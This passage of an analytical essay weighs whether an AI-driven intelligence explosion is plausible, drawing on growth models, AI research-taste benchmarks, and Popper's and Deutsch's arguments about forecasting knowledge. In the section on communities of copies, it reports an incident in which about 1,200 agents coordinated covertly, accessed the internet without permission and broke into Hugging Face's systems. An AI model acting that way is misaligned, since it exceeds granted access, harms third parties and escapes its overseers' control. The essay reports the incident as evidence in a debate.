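| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
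| 0 | No change | No change |

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of the research. If that share is half, a λ of 0.6 has the effect of only 0.3, which is too low for an explosion if β is 0.4. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating without limit only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and point out that human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves.

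But a σ slightly below 1 does little to slow growth at first. In the third row of the table, research effort could still rise 325-fold before reaching its ceiling, which would be enough to bring major changes within a few years.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

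A second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, so experiments get more expensive as those AI models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the observations are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption is especially bad for the second model because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. It also puts training computing on both sides of the regression, so the estimate depends only on how the number of employees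 changed.

The first result is not very secure either. Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks all gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated computing costs differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893, which is below the threshold. All the observations also come from companies that were hiring people, so they may not show what would happen if research labour rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

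A year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, although researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones. To show that more AI researchers could make a large difference, Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. It probably would, but this doesn't show that ten times as many would make a large difference. If σ is 0.5 and the inputs have equal weight, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 82%, while increasing it tenfold raises effort by only 82%.

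### Fewer and better experiments

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If AI is no better at this than people are, the term stays constant and makes no difference. But if AI keeps getting better at it, the same chips support more and more useful experiments, and thinking can ease the bottleneck even when σ is zero.

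In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a related skill they call experimental research taste, the ability to design good experiments for a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. To separate judgement from programming ability, they had the model under test describe its experiments to a second AI system, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

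Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt was the standard. The main measure was how much computing a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight or large. The multipliers of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

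This is good evidence that better thinking can replace some computing. It is less clear that the replacement is accelerating. The newest models reached a given result much faster than earlier ones, but the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. An AI model that saves computing in a 40-hour experiment on one chip may not be able to save it when the only informative experiments are close to the size of a leading model. Whitfill and Wu's second model predicts a bottleneck when experiments must be that large.

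### Brains and civilisations

The AI researcher François Chollet makes the social version of the objection in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thinks a brain is only one part of what solves problems, along with a body, an upbringing, tools and other people. A smart person who grew up in the jungle, he writes, would be "but a hairless ape". Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve major outstanding problems, which suggests to him that they are limited by their surroundings rather than their brains.

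No individual human could build a human-level AI without a civilisation's books, computers and mathematics. Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI could not build its own successor alone either. It would contribute to a civilisation that has long been improving itself, and whose progress he considers roughly linear.

Yudkowsky answers that much of this would also apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on their surroundings, and even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer that no human could reach the moon. He similarly thinks that human geniuses are a poor guide to what a mind with a better design or far greater speed could do, because Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's and was not 10,000 times as fast.

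Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. People had built up a large body of knowledge about Go by studying old games and playing against masters. The program used none of this knowledge and surpassed all human players after three days. Its success is a convincing counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo a community's accumulated knowledge.

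Accurate data about Go, however, is very easy to generate. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, could play as many games as its computers allowed, and received the correct result of each one. Data is harder to get in AI research, because a researcher can measure a new model's score exactly but may have to spend months training the model first.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent science has progressed linearly. He blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He may be right, but in the reply he offers this as his impression and doesn't argue for it.

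Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg put the social objection more precisely in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They distinguish intelligence (an individual's cognitive capacity) from techne (a broader ability to solve problems that includes using tools). Human techne has grown enormously over recorded history, though human intelligence has not changed much. They conclude that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive.

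Companies design advanced chips and AI models with thousands of employees and a great deal of equipment. A machine could outthink every one of those employees and still be a worse designer than the company. This is a problem for Good's argument, which assumes only that his ultraintelligent machine is better than any individual at designing machines.

However, an AI system learns from a large part of the written record and can use the same programming tools and data centres as human researchers. It therefore starts with much of the know-how and technology that humans have built up, at least for work on software. It can't gain the use of factories or laboratories as easily.

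### A community of copies

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also think that intelligence is social, but they don't rule out an explosion. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, they expect the next intelligence explosion to resemble a growing city of human and artificial minds rather than a single godlike machine.

A simple reply to Chollet is that if discovery takes a community, AI systems could form one. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the computing power now available to one leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

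There is some evidence that such systems can organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had planned this joint work, although it did not involve making scientific discoveries.

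A million copies may still be a poor substitute for a million scientists. Copies of one model share the same training, so they probably have many of the same blind spots, and they may all try the same idea first. In Jones's equation, this would mean a low λ. Developers could give the copies different information or train several different models, but it is hard to know how much variety this would produce.

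Yudkowsky mentions a chess game that shows how little extra minds can add. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks the crowd lost because human speech is slow, which makes it hard to combine many brains into a better one. AI systems can exchange information much faster, so they might combine better, but they would still need a good way to choose among a thousand suggestions.

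### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that there is any fundamentally better kind of thinking for machines to discover. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He compares this to the universality of computers. With enough time and memory, a basic computer can run any program that a more advanced one can.

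If Deutsch is right, a machine could think faster than people, remember more or know more, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand. Vinge's analogy would then fail, because dogs can't explain anything, whereas humans could eventually explain anything a superintelligence could.

An explosion could still happen without a new kind of mind, because the growth models require only more researchers or faster ones. Differences in speed can also be enormous. A home computer from the 1980s could in principle train a modern language model with enough memory, but it would take longer than human civilisation has existed.

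Deutsch's view makes knowledge more important. Perhaps a good researcher differs from a bad one mainly in knowing which questions and experiments are worthwhile. Machines would then have to acquire that knowledge by guessing and testing, as people do, and some of the tests would be slow. But machines would have one large advantage, because a program can copy what another has learned, while every new human has to start from scratch, as Yudkowsky points out in his reply to Chollet.

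### AI systems doing research

AI systems have already done some research of their own. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems produced better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem. An automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In some situations, AI systems predict which research ideas will work more accurately than experts do.

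These results show that AI can do some of the thinking that research needs in a field where experiments run on computers, but not that thinking was the main thing limiting the field's progress. It is also easier to publish at a workshop than at the main conference. The quality of AI's thinking is still uneven, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

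Mathematics would be a cleaner test because it needs no laboratory. If a shortage of thinking limits progress in any field, it should do so in mathematics. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman there long before it is superhuman in general. They also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

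These delays would not affect every technology equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

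## Can the growth of knowledge be predicted?

Estimating how much sooner AI would find a vaccine means forecasting the results of research that nobody has done yet. Karl Popper thought nobody could make such forecasts scientifically. He gave his reasons in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against what he called historicism, the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. One of his main targets was Marxism, whose followers expected capitalism to collapse under worsening crises and give way to socialism.

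### Popper's argument

A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument from the preface. It has five steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
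5. So historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism "collapses".

Few people would dispute step 1. Step 3 follows from the first two because a new discovery can upset a forecast about almost anything. A doctor in 1900 who forecast deaths from infection in 1960 would have gone wrong by leaving out antibiotics, however good the 1900 figures were. Richard McDonough, who restates the argument in a similar form, thinks it refutes the forms of historicism that claim to be scientific.

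The difficulty lies in step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this wasn't a proof, but said he had one elsewhere, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It was supposed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

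A puzzle helps show why self-prediction is difficult. Suppose a computer must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Either answer is wrong, because "yes" predicts a "no" that the computer didn't give, and "no" denies the answer it just gave. Popper's own proof is more elaborate and also involves time. A machine that predicts its result by working through the whole calculation finishes only when it has the result, which is too late to predict it. Popper applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors, since a society that predicted its own future knowledge would also have to predict what its predictors were going to find.

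This limit applies to predicting one's own discoveries. A mathematics teacher can often predict what a student will work out next week because the teacher already knows it, but humanity has no teacher who knows what it will discover. If machines became much better at research than people, they might be able to predict some human discoveries, but people would be poorly placed to predict the machines' discoveries.

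The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". But most people who forecast AI progress don't claim certainty, and a proof that nobody can be certain of the future doesn't show that all guesses about it are equally good.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes the more basic objection that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that there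 will be any discoveries that people today can't foresee.

The objection is correct but matters less than it seems to. The article accepts that past discoveries have constantly surprised people and that future ones probably will too. Popper's conclusion can rest on that experience instead of on logic, but its strength then depends on how much, and in what ways, discoveries have been surprising.

### Forecasting the pace without the content

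Suppose a patent office grants 300,000 patents one year, 306,000 the next and 312,000 the year after. A forecaster could reasonably expect about 318,000 in the fourth year without being able to describe any of them. This forecast is about the growth of knowledge, or at least of patents, and Popper's argument does not rule it out.

The example is slightly too easy, because a patent takes a long time to get. Inventors have already made most of next year's inventions, and the applications are waiting in the office. Computer chips are a better test. Anyone who extended Moore's law in 1975 would have been about right for almost forty years, without knowing how to make any of the later chips. So people can sometimes forecast the pace of discovery a long way ahead. (Popper would have called this a trend and not a law, which means that it can stop.)

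Moore's law held partly because chip companies used it to set their targets. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* makes the general point that people's goals influence their research and therefore what they later know. A forecast can come true partly because it is also a plan. AI companies now plan to automate AI research, which makes it more likely that they will. But wanting something is not enough to achieve it, as centuries of failed attempts to turn lead into gold show.

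Forecasters can do well at predicting a total made up of many small successes. If 1,000 research projects each have a 10% chance of success and don't affect each other, about 100 will succeed, and the number will fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. Forecasters can predict this without knowing which projects will succeed. If everything instead depends on one breakthrough with a 10% chance of happening each year, they can say only that it probably won't happen this year and that it has a 65% chance of happening within ten years. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the 10% is known. Forecasters might be able to estimate the success rate of research projects from earlier ones, but they have no such record for a breakthrough that has never happened.

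The intelligence explosion is a hard case for prediction because the pace of progress depends on what is discovered. A new patent rarely changes how many patents people apply for the following year. But in Good's loop, each improvement is supposed to affect how quickly the next one comes, so an unforeseen idea could change the pace of all later progress. The growth equations treat the returns parameter r as fixed or as changing in a known way. A forecaster who relies on them over many generations of machines has to assume that no discovery will change r unexpectedly. Popper's argument is a good reason not to be confident in this assumption, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

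### Wheels and televisions

People can also predict that someone will make a certain kind of discovery. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes an example from the writer Nassim Taleb in *No nonsense* (2013), in which a Stone Age thinker must forecast the future for the tribe's chief planner. A forecast that leaves out the wheel will miss most of what happens, but a thinker who can describe the wheel already knows how to build one.

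Mises Wire mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. They could do this because they were describing only what the device would do, which was to show distant events as they happened. Predicting the wheel is different because a wheel is so simple that describing it is practically the same as designing it.

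"A machine that designs machines better than people do" describes a machine by what it does, not how it works, as someone could have described a television before it was invented. Good could therefore predict such a machine without knowing how to build it, and Popper's argument doesn't make the prediction incoherent. However, describing what something does is no evidence that it is possible, since a perpetual motion machine is as easy to describe as a television.

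To predict such a machine responsibly, we need a separate reason to think it can exist. We have a good one for human-level AI, because human brains exist and are made of ordinary matter. This suggests that human-level AI is possible, as television was, rather than impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, though it doesn't tell us when engineers will build it. Nobody has a comparable example for the fortieth machine in Good's sequence.

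### Deutsch against probabilities

Deutsch takes Popper's argument further. According to a LessWrong thread, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, he told a group of transhumanists at Oxford that people can't even assign probabilities to a future that depends on new knowledge. This would rule out expected utility, the standard method of making decisions under uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The method requires a list of outcomes, but Deutsch argues that people don't know what the possible outcomes are, what steps will lead to them, or what options they will have along the way.

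Someone in 1900 who tried to list the ways a city might be destroyed by 1950 might have included fire, flood, siege and earthquake, with a probability for each. The atomic bomb would have been missing from the list altogether, rather than listed with a low probability.

A forecaster can add "something I haven't thought of" to a list of possibilities, but it is hard to know what probability to give it. This is a strong objection to precise forecasts, such as a 7% chance of an intelligence explosion in a particular year. But if nobody can give the explosion a probability, nobody can say that the probability is negligible either, and a government has to decide without an estimate whether to prepare.

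Deutsch also argued in the talk that open-ended technological progress is possible, and the thread's author thinks this repeats the mistake Deutsch had warned against. A defender of Deutsch replies that his optimism is conditional. Deutsch says that people can solve their problems if they learn how, but he doesn't predict that they will. The reply seems right, and it means that neither believers nor sceptics can use Deutsch's optimism to forecast what AI will do.

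The thread's best objection is that people can predict that a chess program much better than they are will win, even though they can't predict its moves. Anyone who could predict the moves would play at least as well as the program. Similarly, someone can be confident that a mind will solve a problem without being able to foresee how.

The chess example shows that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the details, but it supports the intelligence explosion argument only to the extent that research resembles chess. We are confident that a strong program will win because of its record in thousands of earlier games against similar opponents under the same rules, and because the starting position gives both sides a reasonable chance. With a lone king against a king and queen, even the best program will usually lose to a competent amateur, because there is no winning move to find.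 Each generation of machines in Good's loop faces a new research problem, and nobody knows in advance whether there is a further improvement to find.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper accepted some forecasts about society. He wrote in the preface that economists can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He called practical predictions of this kind technological and contrasted them with prophecies. His example in the book was a typhoon. "A typhoon is coming" is a prophecy, though it may be very useful to people who need to take shelter. "If this shelter is to withstand a typhoon, it needs concrete buttresses on the north side" is a technological prediction. Such predictions describe what will follow if people do something, and people can then decide whether to do it.

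Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse scientifically because the solar system repeats itself and almost nothing outside disturbs it. Popper thought historicists were wrong to expect the same from history, which doesn't repeat itself in this way and which people can interfere with. The historian Peter Turchin makes a similar distinction between prediction and prophecy. He makes predictions about societies to test his theories of how they change, and regards "life on Earth will end in 2012" as an example of prophecy.

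Kurzweil's forecast of a transformation around 2045 is a prophecy in this sense, because it gives a date and depends on a trend continuing. Good's argument looks more like a technological prediction, since it concerns what would happen *if* someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing prevents the machines from using their abilities.

Good's statement has the "if... then" form of a technological prediction, like the engineer's advice about the typhoon shelter, but the part after "then" depends on discoveries that nobody has made. The engineer who recommends buttresses knows how concrete behaves under load and can test a wall before building the shelter. Good had no comparable theory of how research responds to better researchers. Economists have tried to supply one with growth equations. Within their models, growth is certain to accelerate if r is above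 1 and stays there, but predicting that r will stay above 1 for the next forty generations is closer to prophecy.

In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Silcox places the singularity in a "border zone" between technological prediction and prophecy. People who write about it regard it as a product of human ingenuity, which makes it sound like an engineering project, but also as reflecting the permanent limits of human reason, since the machines are supposed to be beyond our understanding. Many add that it is inevitable and follows from broad patterns in human history, which is the kind of claim Popper attacked.

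Silcox seems right about the literature as a whole, but some of its claims can be tested and others can't, and sometimes both kinds appear in the same argument. An engineer could predict what would happen if a laboratory gave its AI system control of its own training, and then test the prediction on a small system. Nobody can do the same for the claim that history is heading towards a singularity. Christian Perone, a critic who sees a comeback of historicism among singularity writers, draws a fair distinction between making such predictions, which he considers important, and giving a personal prediction scientific status, which he objects to.

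### A forecast of the end of forecasting

Vinge's version of the singularity is the hardest to fit into this distinction. He predicts an event after which people will have to discard their models. The 1993 paper also gives a timetable, quoted in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, in which people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

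Vinge can predict, without contradicting himself, that beyond some point his predictions will stop working. Weather forecasters likewise know that their forecasts of rain on a particular day are almost useless more than a couple of weeks ahead.

To give a date for superhuman intelligence, Vinge has to predict the decades of discoveries that would lead to it, and Popper's argument applies to those discoveries as much as to any others. In 1993 Vinge predicted that we would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Whether the means existed by 2023 is debatable, but the human era has not ended.

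Vinge also makes a forecast about the period in which he says forecasting fails. "The human era will be ended" describes the world after superhuman intelligence, so if all models fail there, this one does too. Vinge could reply that a few very general predictions remain possible, just as one can predict the winner of a chess game without predicting the moves. That is reasonable, but someone who holds this view can't also say that the event ends forecasting altogether.

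If Popper is right, Vinge's event is also less special, because people have never been able to foresee new knowledge. Vinge's claim makes more sense as a matter of degree. Suppose long-range forecasts become useless after about twenty years of discoveries at the present pace. If research became ten times as fast, they would become useless after about two years. Some forecasting would always be possible, but governments would have much less warning. This version of the claim doesn't require a moment when every model fails or a mind that humans can never understand. But it assumes that research will speed up, so it can't be used as independent evidence that this will happen.

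### Häggström's replies

Some critics think the whole subject falls outside science. The mathematician David Sumpter argued this in a 2013 guest post on Häggström's blog. He wrote that scientists make models, test the predictions against data, and revise the models. He didn't think people who discussed an intelligence explosion were doing this, and he called their arguments nonsense.

Häggström, who was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely, replied by comparing the subject to climate science. Nobody can directly test a statement about the climate many decades from now, but climate scientists can derive it from models that they can test, such as those of the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Similarly, people who study the explosion can use evidence such as the growth of computing power or the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once. Häggström admitted that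 climate science stands on incomparably firmer ground, but argued that a young subject with little evidence is not necessarily unscientific.

The comparison with climate science answers the charge that untested forecasts can't be scientific. Climate scientists usually work out what would follow from several possible levels of carbon dioxide emissions, rather than trying to predict how much people will emit. This makes their results conditional in the way Popper approved of. But the physics that connects emissions to temperature is well tested, while the connection between better AI and faster improvement of AI is the least tested part of the explosion argument.

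Sumpter says much the same in the comments. He could build many plausible models of future AI, some predicting an explosion and others not, but each would have many parameters that he couldn't estimate from the data. He also explains that by "nonsense" he meant the sort of judgement someone dividing up research money makes about a field with little evidence behind it. By this point the disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a subject needs before it deserves funding, and Popper's argument has little bearing on that.

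Häggström also read Sumpter as claiming that an intelligence explosion is very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that can stay on its feet for two minutes in a light wind. Sumpter denied meaning this, but the argument is fairly common. To show that a much harder task can be almost as likely to succeed, Häggström gave the example of a half marathon that he had finished in all 16 of his attempts. Running the whole race is many times harder than running the first 500 metres, but he put his chance of finishing at about 97%, compared with 99.5% for the first 500 metres.

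The race contains about 42 stretches of 500 metres. If he had an independent 99.5% chance of completing each one, his chance of finishing would be 81%. His actual chance is higher because the stretches are not independent, and a runner who is fit enough for the tenth is probably fit enough for the eleventh. Independence also matters for Good's loop. Chalmers needs 49 successful generations in a row, with a 10% gain in each. If each generation has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole sequence has a chance of about 0.6%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 61%. If success in one generation makes success in the next more likely, the chance could be higher. So we can infer little about the probability from difficulty alone, as Häggström says, but to expect a long sequence of steps to succeed, we need a reason to think that they succeed or fail together.

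### Burden of proof

In a later post, Häggström defines what he calls "vulgopopperianism". Popper is best known for the view that scientific theories must be open to refutation, and he emphasised an asymmetry between some pairs of hypotheses. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. A vulgopopperian likes this asymmetry so much that he sees it everywhere. Given two competing hypotheses, he treats the one he prefers as true until someone conclusively proves the other.

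Häggström's example is a dispute with two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, about whether human technology could produce superintelligence by 2100. All three agreed that it was possible in principle. By Häggström's account, his colleagues dismissed every argument that it might be achievable this century as showing a "mere logical possibility", and only an actual superintelligence, the equivalent of the black swan, could have changed their minds.

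Häggström then imagines a vulgopopperian on the other side, who insists that if superintelligence is out of reach until 2100, there must be some provable obstacle, and that we should assume superintelligence is within reach until someone shows what the obstacle is. Häggström considers both positions equally arbitrary. When Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the world, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments for thinking the collider safe, but he knew of no similar arguments for AI.

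This is a good answer to people who treat "not proven" as "false". It doesn't follow that the two hypotheses are equally probable, and Häggström doesn't say that they are. He also discusses only whether superintelligence will be achievable by 2100. An intelligence explosion is a more specific claim, because it requires superintelligence to arrive quickly and by a particular route. Superintelligence might instead arrive after decades of steady work by human researchers. Someone who gives Häggström's two hypotheses even odds should therefore give an explosion by 2100 a probability below 50%.

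Popper's actual argument, unlike the popular version of it, applies equally to predictions that superintelligence will be built and predictions that it won't. The claim that nobody will find out how to build superintelligence this century is as much a forecast about future knowledge as the claim that somebody will. A sceptic who uses Popper against Kurzweil's date therefore can't also promise that superintelligence won't be built.

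### A trilemma for the singularity

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a trilemma for people who believe that a singularity is likely soon and that humanity should act to make it go well. According to the trilemma, the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and each possibility creates a problem for their view.

Taken literally, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer. One of the examples is water spinning down a drain. Its speed is roughly

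s = c / r,

where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant that depends on how fast the water was turning to begin with. (This r has nothing to do with the returns parameter.) If the water moves at 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the centre, it moves at 1 metre per second at 1 centimetre, and infinitely fast at the centre itself. Real water never does this. The infinity shows only that the formula has broken down, and the trilemma's author expects the same of any literal technological singularity.

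That argument only refutes people who expect machine intelligence to become infinite, and hardly anyone does. The author also criticises Chalmers for describing a process that reaches infinity and then conceding that physics would stop it. This seems unfair. An engineer can use the drain formula 1 centimetre from the centre and reject it at the centre, and the water does speed up as it moves inward. Growth that follows a hyperbolic curve up to a thousand times the human level and then levels off would still be an intelligence explosion.

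In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a radical transformation of civilisation by technology before about 2050. The usual support for it is the Argument from Acceleration, which extends past trends. The objection is that the trends are underdetermined, because the same data fit both exponential growth and an S-shaped curve that flattens out. This is a real problem for Kurzweil, but much less of one for Good, whose argument doesn't depend on a trend. The trilemma's author finds it difficult to imagine an equally influential argument for the singularity that doesn't rely on acceleration. Good's argument is one, but the author discusses it only under the literal meaning of singularity. It doesn't belong there, because it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

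The author then goes beyond saying that the data can't decide, and claims that the evolution of complexity in the universe follows a natural law of S-shaped growth, so technology should eventually level off too. Technology probably will level off at some point, but predicting the course of history from a general law of development is historicism again, this time on the sceptical side. We also can't infer from such a law whether technology will level off before machines overtake people or long afterwards.

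If "singularity" is nonsense, then the claim that one is coming soon is meaningless. This objection applies most strongly to Vinge's version, at least when it means that every model fails, because it is hard to say what anyone would observe if that happened. Versions that specify a quantity and its growth rate are meaningful, because they could turn out to be false. The trilemma's author recommends giving up the concept of a singularity, while accepting that machines with superhuman intelligence might still arrive. Giving up the concept would not affect Good's argument, since none of its six steps mentions a singularity.

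## Does the historical record show a law of acceleration?

Technology would have to level off if its growth followed an S-shaped law, or take off if it followed a law of acceleration. Popper thought there were no such laws, only trends. Unlike a law of nature, which applies everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he complained that historicists overlook these conditions and end up believing in "absolute trends", such as a general tendency towards progress.

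Suppose a kettle heats water from 20°C to 80°C in three minutes. Extending that trend gives 180°C after eight minutes, but the water stops getting hotter at 100°C. The laws of physics explain both the rise and the limit. Nobody could infer the limit from the temperature readings of the first three minutes alone, however many they took.

We can rely on a trend only as far as we know what keeps it going. Jordan (1963) points out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that even if we know some of the conditions, we can never be certain that we have considered all of them.

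### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil claims that biological evolution and technology both follow a "law of accelerating returns." He argues that progress speeds up because each stage produces better tools for creating the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

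This at least gives the trend a cause. But the acceleration continues only if a replacement arrives every time, and past replacements don't guarantee the next one. In Popper's terms, Kurzweil's "law" is still a trend because it depends on that condition.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess thinks Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil holds that the twentieth century's achievements would have taken only 20 years at the rate of progress in 2000, and that the next doubling takes 14 years and the one after that seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil doesn't expect that, so his view requires the halving to stop at some point, but his law doesn't specify when.

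Some of Kurzweil's evidence consists of measurements, such as the number of computations a dollar buys. The broader claim, that change has accelerated since the beginning of life or even of the universe, relies on lists of milestones. His charts show how long ago each milestone happened and how long it took for the next one to arrive. These gaps shrink from billions of years to decades.

### How to make a milestone chart

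Modis collected the data behind one of Kurzweil's central charts, and he acknowledges the data's weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He combined 15 timelines, of which only 12 were independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Together the timelines contained 302 milestones, which he grouped into 28 clusters.

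He then needed a way to measure how much change each cluster brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. It follows that

change = constant / time until the next milestone.

The last five clusters, dated in years before 2000, are the Renaissance (539), the Industrial Revolution (223), modern physics with cars and aeroplanes (100), DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy (50), and the internet with the human genome (5). The gaps between them are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. By this formula, the Industrial Revolution brought 2.6 times as much change as the Renaissance, and modern physics brought 2.5 times as much as the Industrial Revolution.

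Modis's amounts of change come entirely from the dates of his milestones and the assumption that all milestones are equally important, not from observation. The dates, in turn, depend on how he grouped events. If he had counted physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as five milestones, the gaps between them would have been a few years, and change around 1900 would have looked many times faster.

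The charts may also count too many recent events. Modis recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. People remember recent events better than old ones, and he concedes that this alone could explain the whole pattern of acceleration.

A list of important events can show an acceleration that never happened if older events are less likely to be included. Suppose that one important event always happens every ten years, and that the chance of an event being listed is 10 divided by its age in years, so an event from 100 years ago has a 10% chance and one from 1,000 years ago has a 1% chance. On average, the list will include one event for every 39 years between 10 and 100 years ago, one for every 391 years between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and one for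 every 3,909 years between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. Events would seem to crowd towards the present whether the list was drawn up in 1500 or 2000.

Some things really have sped up, and fading memory can't explain those cases. Archaeologists find stone tools that barely changed over hundreds of thousands of years, and transistor counts don't depend on what people remember. But we can't tell from the milestone charts how much things have sped up, or whether the acceleration is one process that follows a single law.

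The same milestones also fit several curves. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes them with a hyperbolic curve. Modis compared an exponential curve, in which each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the one before, with an S-shaped one. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The S-shaped curve predicted the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

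The exponential version failed because world-changing milestones did not start arriving every six days in 2022. The S-shaped version has not been tested much. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared, and suggests that the one due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements that includes AI. But someone else could plausibly count the deep learning breakthroughs between 2012 and 2017 as a milestone. Either curve is hard to disprove if whoever compiles the list decides what counts as a milestone.

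### The case for S-curves

Modis has a more general argument, which doesn't depend on milestones. He thinks that natural growth never stays exponential, because its speed depends on how much growth is still to come as well as on how much has already happened. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass, and then run out of it. The result is the logistic curve,

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

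where M is the ceiling, a is the steepness and t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling.

Early on, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one. When the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1% higher. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people would notice the difference by then. So if growth still looks exponential, the ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level, and it could be millions of times that level.

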